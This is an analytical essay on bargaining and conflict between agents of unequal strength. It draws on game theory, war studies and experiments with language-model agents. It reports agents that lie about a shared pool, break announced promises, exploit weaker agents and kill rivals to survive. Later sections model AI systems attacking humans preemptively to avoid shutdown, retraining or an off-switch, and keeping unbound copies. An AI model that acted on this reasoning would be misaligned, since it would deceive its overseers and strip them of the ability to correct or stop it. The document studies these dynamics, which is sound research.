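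In one example, each of four agents competes with the other three, and each contest has a prize of 1,000. When all are equally strong, their total effort is 4.992. If one agent's effort becomes five times as effective, the total falls about 2%, to 4.888. The three weaker agents put less effort into fighting the strong one, since they are likely to lose, and about a third more into fighting each other.

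The strong agent also reduces its effort, by 5%, but each unit is now five times as effective. Its expected winnings rise from 1,500 to 2,826, while each other agent's fall from 1,500 to 1,058. Conflict falls slightly if we measure it by total effort, but nearly doubles, from 4.992 to 9.63, if we weight that effort by its effectiveness.

If one agent becomes weaker instead of stronger, its rivals again spend less effort on it and more on each other. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny prove that, in networks where every agent has the same number of opponents, a small change in one agent's effectiveness away from equality reduces its rivals' total effort. Helping a weak agent catch up can therefore increase total fighting.

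A capability gap and a motivation gap can have opposite effects on the amount of fighting. When one agent instead valued victory over a particular rival ten times as much, total effort rose slightly, to 5.021, because that agent fought so much harder.

Some evidence from real wars suggests the same shift. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny cite research on the Great War of Africa, a conflict among many armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It found that arms embargoes could reduce fighting by the targeted groups by 40–60%, but that fighting between the other groups increased.

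## What stronger language-model agents take from weaker ones

According to bargaining theory, a stronger side should get a larger share without having to fight. Researchers can test this on language-model agents by changing an agent's position, model or information and replaying the same game. In most of these experiments no agent can attack another, so the results show how much an advantaged agent takes peacefully, but not whether it would have attacked if it could.

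### A leader who takes last

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Abhilekh Borah gave one agent an advantage through the rules alone. Four agents share a pool worth $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, an agent normally takes between $0 and $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the original $120, so the four can together take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

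An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking another $3 earns it $1 but lowers every agent's share of the pool, including its own, by 75 cents. The taker gains 25 cents overall, and the other three agents lose $2.25 between them.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time. In the others, a leader chooses after the other three. The leader is either a boss, who has the same $30 limit as the rest, or a king, who can take everything that remains. In one version, the king also tells the others, who can't see the pool, how large it is, and may lie.

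Eleven models played each version five times. A model's survival rate is the share of its runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted | Average fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 52 of 55 | |
| Boss with a $30 limit | 36 of 55 | 34.5% |
| King with no limit | 15 of 55 | 72.7% |
| King who also announces the pool's size | 7 of 55 | 87.3% |

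The 55 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Some models' five runs came out identical and count for little more than one. Borah also tested two models with settings that made their answers more random. GPT-4o-mini's kings still destroyed the pool in every run, while GPT-4o's preserved it in at least four runs out of five.

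Models differed greatly under the same rules. With a king, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash each sustained the pool in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in three and o3 in two. The other seven models never did, including GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o and whose pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

Across the eleven models, the larger the share of the remaining pool a leader (the "king") took, the sooner the pool tended to collapse (a correlation of −0.86). Part of this correlation is built into the measure. A king that takes everything in the first round scores 100% and ends the game at once, while a king that waits until the last round scores lower because its one large take is averaged with eleven small ones. The king was also not always solely responsible for the collapse, since o4-mini's ordinary agents took more than a sustainable equal share in every round they played under a king.

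### When taking more leaves the leader with less

Most kings with no limit on what they could take earned very little. Suppose the other three agents take $45, leaving $75. If the king takes $15, it earns $20 for the round and the pool refills. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. Taking everything gains the king $5 once but loses it about $20 in every later round, so even a selfish king should hold back until the end.

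Four GPT-5 agents earned a total of $925 as equals but only $185 with a king. Even if the king had received all $185, it would have earned less than the $231 that each equal agent averaged, so it didn't profit from its power. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result, at least for GPT-4o-mini, whose kings took 96% of what remained even though the model answered all 50 test questions about sustainable takes correctly.

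GPT-4o's kings came closer to the selfish ideal. They took roughly $20 a round until round 12 and then about $75. Their written reasoning included the point that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month.

Borah based the game on a 2011 laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings played a single round and took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took a similar $17.40 in their first round, but the resemblance is misleading. The human kings had no later earnings to protect, so their position was closer to that of GPT-4o's kings in round 12.

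The clearest case of extraction is the GPT-5 group with one boss and three workers. The boss took about $30 a round and each worker about $9, whereas equal agents took about $15 each. The four together still took less than $60 a round, so the pool lasted in all five runs. The published figures imply that the boss finished with about $293 and each worker with about $216. The workers had left more for the boss before it took anything, much as B conceded computing time to A.

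Moving last can also be a disadvantage. When Gemini 3.1 Flash played, the agents that chose first took more than an equal share in all 12 rounds, while the king, who chose last, did so in only one. This left the king to choose between taking a small share and ruining the pool.

Lying mainly changed how the pool was divided. In the six models Borah studied most closely, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encourages the others to take less. The pool didn't collapse significantly sooner than with an ordinary king, but the king's share of what remained rose from 56% to 65%. The kings were told that the figure they announced need not be true, which comes close to suggesting a lie.

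Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made almost no difference to how the two models Borah tested behaved, so the rules probably matter more than the associations of the words. All four agents in a run used the same model, so the leader's advantage came entirely from its position.

### Better models as negotiators

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' capability instead. They had over 30 models play more than 5,000 games in total, dividing items, negotiating treaties or deciding which shared projects to fund. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

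More capable agents increased the total value of the outcome and took more from weaker agents. Suppose two weak models reach deals worth 80 points and get 40 each. A stronger model then replaces one of them and finds better trades worth 100 points, but keeps 65. The remaining weak model gets 35, five points less than before, even though the total rose by 20. If the stronger model had kept only 55, both sides would have gained.

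According to Zhang and colleagues, play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. But *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that greater capability helped only sometimes when the agents' interests conflicted strongly. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its results either.

The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), an earlier version of the work, compared the outcomes with standards of fairness. For items and treaties, it used the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Under this standard, two sides dividing a sum of money would split it evenly if they valued money equally and would each get nothing without a deal.

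The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games. The later study found that treaty bargaining was more stable across capability gaps than the other two games. Both findings can be true if stronger agents take more than a fair share in treaties but their share changes little as the gap widens. In the funding game, agents had more trouble coordinating on which projects to fund, which may have left less to exploit.

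LMArena ratings don't measure an agent's ability to harm or coerce. In these negotiations a stronger agent gains through skill, so we can't infer from the results how much it could get by threatening to disable its rival.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect of an agent's skill in dollars. In December 2025, models negotiated in four parallel markets to buy and sell belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

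For the same item, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People represented by the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Complaints would therefore be a poor way for an operator to detect that stronger agents are taking value from weaker ones.

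Capability may also matter more in one role than another. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the choice of seller's model affected prices in simulated shops much more than the choice of buyer's model. Anthropic's estimates for buyers and sellers were nearly the same, so this pattern doesn't hold in every market.

### When information and leverage don't help

Language models often fail to use what they know about a rival, although an agent that knows its rival's limits should be able to demand almost as much as the rival is willing to give. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents usually worked out early what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this to trade something the other side valued for something they wanted themselves. The better-informed side often made concessions for little in return.

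*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested captured less of the available surplus when given informative clues about their counterparts. Grok 4.20 was the most accurate at judging what kind of counterpart it faced, but got only middling results. Smaller models tended to struggle even when told the counterpart's type. For stronger models, the harder part was deciding what to do while still unsure of the type.

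Models can also waste a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some buyers and sellers a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and gave others a poor alternative and a tight deadline. Models generally conceded more in the strong position than in the weak one, although bargaining theory predicts that the stronger party will hold out for more. As a buyer, o4-mini made its largest concessions when it had the advantage.

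A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share when it bargains with a weaker one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent bargained with unequal information. More capable models created more value for the two sides together, but the split depended heavily on which companies' models faced each other, and the company behind a model could matter more than the model's capability. A model's results against a copy of itself also didn't predict how it would do against another company's model.

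These findings make it hard to attribute unequal shares to a capability gap when the two agents come from different companies, because one may have learned during training to compromise sooner or open with a more extreme offer. Comparing larger and smaller models from the same company, as Anthropic did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### One model among four others

Training can leave a model badly suited to the agents it meets. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play ten rounds of several games. Before each decision, the agents announced what they would do, but they were free to do something else.

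The largest gaps appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each diner earns 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. Whatever the others order, choosing the expensive meal raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 points and lowers each other diner's by 1.2.

| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's average | Average of the others |
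|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The averages are consistent with the four GPT or Claude agents always ordering expensive meals, and Llama ordering cheap ones in about 30% of rounds with GPT and 50% with Claude. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama tending to order cheap meals when the others said they would, while GPT and Claude ordered expensive ones whatever Llama said.

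Llama did worse when it heard more announcements. Its average fell from 0.82 to 0.23 when it spoke last among the GPT agents, after hearing all of their promises. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, although the agents could see who had broken their word.

The experiment didn't vary capability separately, so it doesn't establish that strong models were exploiting a weak one. Five Llama agents playing together almost always ordered cheap meals and averaged 2.99, while five GPT agents averaged 2.00. GPT behaved much the same with or without Llama, announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones, but it gained more beside Llama because Llama sometimes relied on those announcements.

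The effect also depends on the game. Gaps reached 0.45 in a game about contributing to a shared fund but stayed below 0.40 in three others, where a trusting agent's choice transfers points less directly to agents that break their promises.

### How instructions and rules change the outcome

Some of Anthropic's volunteers asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also started with higher asking prices. After accounting for that, the researchers found no significant effect on sales or prices.

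Instructions about an agent's goal can matter much more than instructions about its manner. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for network capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share that depended on its bid relative to the total. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to either of two agents. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

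Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled on the higher, selfish bids, while agents using the same model moved towards the lower ones when told to think about all ten rounds and how lowering bids together would help everyone. Fairness played a large part in the cooperative agents' reasoning, but when the agents were very unequal, they stopped trying to match each other once it became too expensive. An operator who relies on a model to act fairly may therefore find that it stops doing so when the agents are very unequal, which is when the weaker agent most needs fair treatment.

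Rules can also let two agents shut out an equally capable third. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents A, B and C queue for one processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours are cheap, enough for two complete jobs, and no agent can afford a whole job at the later price.

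An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue, but it can first move one other agent to the front. In four of six runs, A used this power after its first stage, each time to move C. B was already next in line, so moving B would have gained A nothing, whereas C might return the favour. In some logs A described this as creating an ally.

When favours were free, A and C tended to keep moving each other ahead until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B couldn't finish its job. When each favour cost $80, their alliance was usually brief, because A could finish its own job without paying to help C again.

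## When bargaining between unequal sides fails

In the dispute over computing time, B avoids an attack by giving A 44 of its 50 hours. The deal can fail if B misjudges A's strength or can't trust A to leave it alone afterwards. A wider gap in strength makes some of these failures more likely and others less likely.

### Hidden strength and greedy demands

Suppose A makes one final demand for a share of the 100 hours. B has a 10% chance of winning a fight, or a 40% chance if it has a defence that A can't see. A fight uses up 5 hours on each side. Without the defence, B can expect 10 − 5 = 5 hours from fighting, so it will accept a demand for 95. With the defence it can expect 35 hours, so it will give up no more than 65.

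A can ask for 65 hours and be sure of getting them, or ask for 95 and risk a fight if the other side has a hidden defence. A fight would bring A 55 hours on average. If A thinks a hidden defence is 50% likely, asking for 95 brings an average of 75 hours, so A should ask for 95 even though half of such disputes will end in a fight. A should ask for 65 only if it thinks the chance of a hidden defence is above 75%.

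| B's chance of winning, without and with the defence | Cost of a fight to A and to B | Safe demand | Greedy demand | Greed pays if the chance of a defence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 5 and 5 | 65 | 95 | 75% |
| 2% and 5% | 8 and 2 | 97 | 100 | 23% |
| 2% and 5% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 75% |

In the second row, A is so much stronger that the defence hardly matters. A can gain only 3 hours by being greedy, so it should usually play safe. But a wide gap often reduces the losses from fighting too, and in the last row A has as much reason to be greedy as in the first. Asymmetry therefore reduces the danger from hidden strength only if fighting still causes large losses.

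B can't solve the problem by announcing its defence, because it would gain 30 hours by claiming a defence it didn't have. Proving that the defence exists might show A how to get round it.

These doubts may be unusually large when one side is an AI system. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict, and that there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. He also expects humans to be overconfident, since many assume AI systems will always be docile.

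Hidden strength is a weaker explanation for long fights, because fighting reveals who is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then, both sides usually know a lot about each other. He thinks the more likely reason such wars continue is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal.

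### The advantage of striking first

Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins 60% of the time, and a fight destroys 10% of the 100 hours. Each side can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 hours from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 54 to stay at peace, and no division of 100 hours can give both that much.

Powell gives the general condition. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, then no division satisfies both sides when

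2f(1 − d) > d

Here the left side of the condition is 0.18 and the right side is 0.1. The condition doesn't include the underlying strength of A or B. If A wins 90% of the fights it starts and 70% of those B starts, A needs 81 hours and B needs 27, which again adds up to 108.

An extreme capability gap can make first strikes less dangerous. If A wins 98% of fights on average, attacking first can add at most two percentage points to its chance of winning, too few to rule out a deal in this example. But this assumes that A stays strong when B attacks first, which may not be true on a server, where the agent that moves first can lock its rival out.

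Even when a peaceful division exists, fear of being attacked first can break it. Suppose fighting destroys 20% of the hours instead of 10%. A now needs 72 hours and B needs 24, so they could agree on 74 and 26. B prefers its 26 hours to the 24 it could expect from attacking first, but if A attacks first, B can expect only 8. B should therefore attack if it thinks the chance that A is about to attack is above 11%. The same threshold applies to A.

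A side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that, in Powell's analysis, this is equivalent to a large and rapid shift in power. Each side might promise not to attack, but neither has a reason to believe the other.

### Stakes that can't be divided

An agent that another permanently deletes can't keep a share of its own existence. Stakes like this seem to leave nothing to bargain over.

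Powell disagrees. If A would win 90% of fights, the two sides could draw lots with a 90% chance for A instead of fighting. Each would have the same chance of getting the prize, without the damage. The difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

Suppose each agent values survival at 100 points and loses 15 points by fighting. If B loses the draw, it can expect 10 − 15 = −5 points from fighting, so it gives up. If A loses the draw, it can expect 90 − 15 = 75 points, so it fights. B knows that A will honour the draw only if A wins it, so B has no reason to take part. Unequal strength makes this failure worse, unless an operator or some other third party can enforce the result.

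Survival can be less all-or-nothing for software agents than for rival honeybee queens, because the winner could pause the loser, store it and restart it later, or let it run more slowly. Whether the loser would accept this depends on its goal and on whether it trusts the winner to restart it. An agent that has to finish a task by noon gains nothing from being restarted at one o'clock.

### An advantage that won't last

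Suppose A and B divide a prize that yields 1 in every period. Both value next period's yield at 90% of this period's, a discount factor of 0.9, so all the yields from this period on are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war reduces A's payoff by 0.5 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. B, the weaker side, makes the offers. A has a 90% chance of winning now, but that will fall to 50% next period and stay there.

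If A fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. If it waits, B can give it at most the entire yield of 1 this period. From next period on, A could get only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 by fighting, so B will offer no more than that. After discounting, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to A, so A attacks.

| Value to A | Its chance falls to 50% | Its chance stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting now | 8.5 | 8.5 |
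| Most B can give this period | 1 | 1 |
| Later periods, discounted | 4.05 | 7.65 |
| Best peace | 5.05 | 8.65 |

If A's chance stays at 90%, peace is worth up to 8.65 to A, and it holds. B can keep the peace by giving A 0.85 in every period. A is equally strong today in both columns, so the attack happens because A's advantage is temporary.

B would willingly promise A 0.85 forever in the first case too. That would be worth 8.5 to A and leave B with 1.5, more than the 1 B could expect from a war even if fighting did it no damage. But once A has weakened, B can keep the peace by giving A only 0.45. A expects B to reduce the amount then, and B has no way to commit itself to 0.85.

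When war brings such small losses, even a small drop in A's chance of winning leads it to attack. A should fight now if that chance will later fall below about 88%. Raising the losses doesn't help much, because it also weakens A's later threats and so reduces what B will concede. With losses of 5, fighting now is worth 4 to A and peace is worth only 1. The losses would have to reach 8, sixteen times the original, before A preferred peace.

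Slowing the decline works better. If A's chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% over 25 periods, or 1.6 percentage points per period, B can always offer enough to prevent an attack. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism behind wars over first-strike advantages and over territory that makes its owner stronger.

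### Shifting strength in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested part of this argument with 72 people in 2009. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other, the responder, could accept the proposal or force a lottery for the whole resource. The lottery reduced each player's payoff by 0.2. The responder had a 70% chance of winning it in the first period, but only 30% after that. After each period, the game had a 30% or 70% chance of continuing, depending on the session.

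In the long game, with a 70% chance of continuing, the lottery was worth 2.13 to the responder in the first period and the best possible peace was worth 1.56, so responders should have refused every first offer. In the short game, with a 30% chance of continuing, the lottery was worth 0.80 and the best possible peace 1.07, so they should have accepted a generous first offer.

| First offers refused, second half of each session | Short game | Long game |
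|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70% of the resource | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 8% of the time. The difference for generous offers is much clearer. In the first half of the sessions, responders' overall refusal rate was about the same in both games, so people seem to have needed some practice to notice the problem.

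Strength shifted by the same amount in every session, so the experiment couldn't compare a temporary advantage with a lasting one. The 0.2 cost was also smaller relative to the total stakes in the long game, which alone could have encouraged refusals. The results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of shifting power.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found the same tendency with a different model. Their subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. A longer future makes cooperation easier when both sides gain from helping each other, but it encourages war when one side can win a lasting advantage by fighting now.

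One AI model's lead over another can be short-lived. GPT-6 Astra could break into the Zero Energy test network and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, but an agent running the newer model might lose its advantage once its rival's operator upgraded too. Neither model is likely to change during a dispute that lasts an afternoon, but a software patch could still end the advantage suddenly. If A learns that the flaw its command exploits will be fixed tonight, it has a stronger reason to attack today.

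### Why the weaker side may attack or refuse a deal

The side that is losing strength may already be the weaker one. Suppose B has a 20% chance of winning now and will have none after the patch. If the prize is still worth 10 and fighting still uses up 0.5, attacking now is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 to B. A can credibly offer at most this period's entire yield of 1, because B will have no leverage after the patch. Since 1.5 is more than 1, B should attack even though it will probably lose.

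A weak side also has good reason to doubt that a much stronger one will stop at its first demand. After the deal over computing time, A had no reason to attack because it would have lost its 94 hours if the attack failed. If B could no longer threaten those hours, A could spend 2 hours on an attack with a 95% chance of taking B's last 6, for an average net gain of 3.7 hours. B would be safe from attack only if it held about 2 hours or less.

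B should therefore be careful about what it gives up. Powell describes a model in which each piece of territory makes its new owner slightly stronger. The weaker side never fights, because each demand is just small enough for it to accept, and the stronger side takes its territory piece by piece without attacking. War becomes possible when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides are patient, the pass would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

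Giving up computing hours is usually a small concession for an agent, but giving up an administrator's password could leave it less able to resist later demands. A weak agent might reasonably agree to give up the hours but fight to keep the password.

### When the stronger side has other reasons to fight

Some failures depend more on the stronger side's own situation. In another of Powell's models, a state contains two factions, and winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80% of the state's resources while it rules and 20% otherwise. It has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. War destroys a quarter of the prize, and a defeat leaves both factions with nothing.

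| State's chance of winning | Ruling faction expects from the best settlement | Ruling faction expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% of the prize | 28% |
| 90% | 46% | 50% |

A stronger state is more likely to go to war here, even though the state as a whole would do better to settle. The same could happen in a team of agents if the agent that decides whether to attack also gains influence over the team by winning.

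A stronger side can also have reason to attack when deterring a weaker rival uses up too much of its share. Suppose A already receives 0.9 in every period and wins 90% of fights. Peace is worth 9 to A and war 8.5, so it should leave B alone. If deterring B uses up 0.1 per period, peace is worth only 8, and A should attack even though its share already matches its strength.

In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Monitoring an untrustworthy rival on the same server may be a similar burden for an agent. A wide capability gap makes an attack more tempting if it reduces the effort of removing the rival more than the effort of watching it.

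### Conflict between advanced AI systems and humans

Several writers have applied these arguments to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the AI as choosing between leaving humans able to shut it down and making sure they can't.

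*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AIs with different goals as players in a game where each side can attack or ignore the other. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack because either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

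Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative and the same for both sides, so the game doesn't show what a capability gap would do. Suppose instead that the AIs are weak and would get only 2,000 by attacking humans who ignored them. The AIs would then prefer peace, but humans would still do better to attack, and the AIs would do better to fight back than to wait.

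Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't deter them, because they already expect to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also consider a legal right not to be deleted. If this right shifted 1,500 in payoff from humans to AIs when humans exploited them and they obeyed, the AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. Humans would get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AIs therefore wouldn't attack, but humans would still extract a great deal from them.

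This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both sides, since the AIs need at least 1,000 and the humans at least 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to expect humans to withdraw the right, because keeping it has a downside for humans. If humans expected AIs to become more powerful, they would have a reason to attack before that happened.

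Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. No court could enforce a promise by one side not to destroy the other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts could enforce many small trades. Suppose trade were worth 300 to each side in every period, or 3,000 to each side over time with a discount factor of 0.9. Peace would then be worth 6,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade would therefore reduce the temptation to attack, but a side that expected the other to attack would still do better to attack as well.

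Trade also requires the weaker side to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell after AIs become better than them at everything. Suppose an AI can do a repair in one hour and a person needs two, but the AI can earn $1,000 an hour doing research. The AI gains by paying the person anything less than $1,000 for the repair. The argument is weaker if the AI can cheaply start another copy to do the work, or if it would gain more by taking the resources that people use.

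Goldstein argues that changing capabilities make bargaining harder. He expects AI systems to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps by improving themselves. Humans would be A in the worked example, strong now and expecting to weaken, so they would have a reason to attack early. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to attack even earlier. A compromise would be hard to find because the main issues in dispute, an off-switch and the right to self-improvement, determine who is stronger.

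Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better to address hidden strength, and capping their growth to address shifting power. He limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. If one side were overwhelmingly stronger, it would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he compares it to a person stepping on an anthill.

### Readable code, binding promises and copies

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions under which such work could help. It can't help if the systems would have avoided conflict anyway. Software agents might avoid conflict more easily than states, because they may be able to inspect each other's code and bind themselves to a promise.

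If only one side in Salib and Goldstein's game bound itself to peace, the other would attack and leave it with nothing. But if each side binds itself to peace only when the other has made the same promise, withdrawing would reduce either side's payoff from 3,000 to 1,000. The worked example has a similar solution if B can install a program that gives A 0.85 in every period and that B can't later change.

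For this to work, an agent has to know what the other has bound itself to do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that existing methods require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that the agents' commitments may be incompatible. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A short program that controls what the model is allowed to do would be easier to check, but the check is only useful if the model can't bypass the program.

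Binding promises can also cause fights. If A binds itself to refuse anything less than 94 hours while B binds itself to refuse anything less than 10, they can't agree on how to divide 100 hours. If one is faster, it can commit first and leave the other to accept what remains. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) describes a model of two parties negotiating over a public good, each with private information about its own costs. In this model, an advance commitment by one party makes agreement less likely.

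Agents could also use code to prove how strong they are. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton studied conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other's program meets certain conditions. B could prove to A that it has a hidden defence if A's program rules out using the details in an attack. A would then ask for 65 hours instead of 95, and there would be no fight.

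But disclosure can hurt agents with nothing impressive to reveal. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B has the defence. Without disclosure, A plays safe and asks for 65 hours, so B keeps 35 whether or not it has the defence. If B could prove that it has the defence, A would take silence as a sign that it doesn't. A defenceless B would then keep only 5 hours. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that the ability to disclose evidence leaves the party that holds it worse off in some equilibria.

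Copying also has mixed effects. An agent with a secure backup has less to fear from a first strike, so it has less reason to attack preemptively. But it could also keep a copy that never promised not to attack, and use that copy to do so. And if an agent can start a thousand more copies overnight, its rivals have to prepare for a sudden shift in power even when neither side's model changes.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies of an AI with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. The three copies on Anthropic's shared server didn't act as one, because their tasks conflicted. Copies of the same model still need to reach a deal when their goals differ.

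## Language-model agents that are free to attack

In the shared-pool and negotiation games, agents could take from each other but not attack. Since 2025, researchers have also built simulations in which language-model agents can kill, rob or bomb each other. Few of these simulations were designed to study unequal strength, so the evidence they provide about it depends on what each one varied.

### Two starving agents

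Masumori and Ikegami ran the simplest of these tests on starving pairs of agents with 20 units of energy each. Staying still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2, so an agent that does nothing lives for about 20 steps. An attack kills the other agent and gives the attacker its energy, and the rules list no penalty for attacking, so attacking first roughly doubles an agent's remaining life.

| Model | Attacks, ordinary prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt |
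|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

The two prompts differed by a single sentence, which told the model that it was a player in a simulation game.

The figures for sharing also point to six trials per model. Under the game prompt, GPT-4o shared energy 0.5 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Six trials give these figures if it shared three times in one trial and never in the other five. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary prompt and in one of six under the game prompt. If the extra sentence had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The zero attack rates are uncertain too, since a model that attacks in 30% of trials has a 12% chance of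 not attacking in any of six.

The models that attacked were not consistently larger than those that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked, while the larger GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Masumori and Ikegami nonetheless conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

They also interpret the attacks as signs of a survival instinct, but a single drive to survive wouldn't produce the pattern of behavior across their experiments. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied only a third of the time, which fits a model that attacks to stay alive. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half the starvation trials, complied every time, and GPT-4o mini usually refused to enter the poison, though it never attacked.

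The starvation test measures how agents respond to scarcity and an easy first strike. It provides little evidence about unequal strength, because either agent can kill the other and they start with the same energy. In longer runs, up to 60 agents with very different energy reserves shared a grid with food on it, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked. But more energy doesn't make an agent stronger, since an agent with 3 units can kill one with 300. It only makes the agent a more rewarding target, and other agents can't see its energy, only its name and position.

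The starvation test could also test unequal strength if a failed attack killed the attacker and the prompt gave both agents the odds. At even odds, an attacker gains nothing on average, because it is as likely to lose its own 20 units as to win its rival's 20. At 90 to 10, the stronger agent gains 18 − 2 = 16 units on average. If a model attacks equally often in both cases, it isn't responding to the odds. The test would also need to include newer models, since all eight in the original experiment date from 2024 or 2025.

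### Foragers who can rob each other

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which the outcome of an attack depends on strength. Eight agents, usually run by GPT-5 mini, live as prehistoric foragers. They lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants, hunting or robbing each other. A robbery's chance of success ranges from 10% to 90%, depending on how much stronger or weaker the robber is than its victim.

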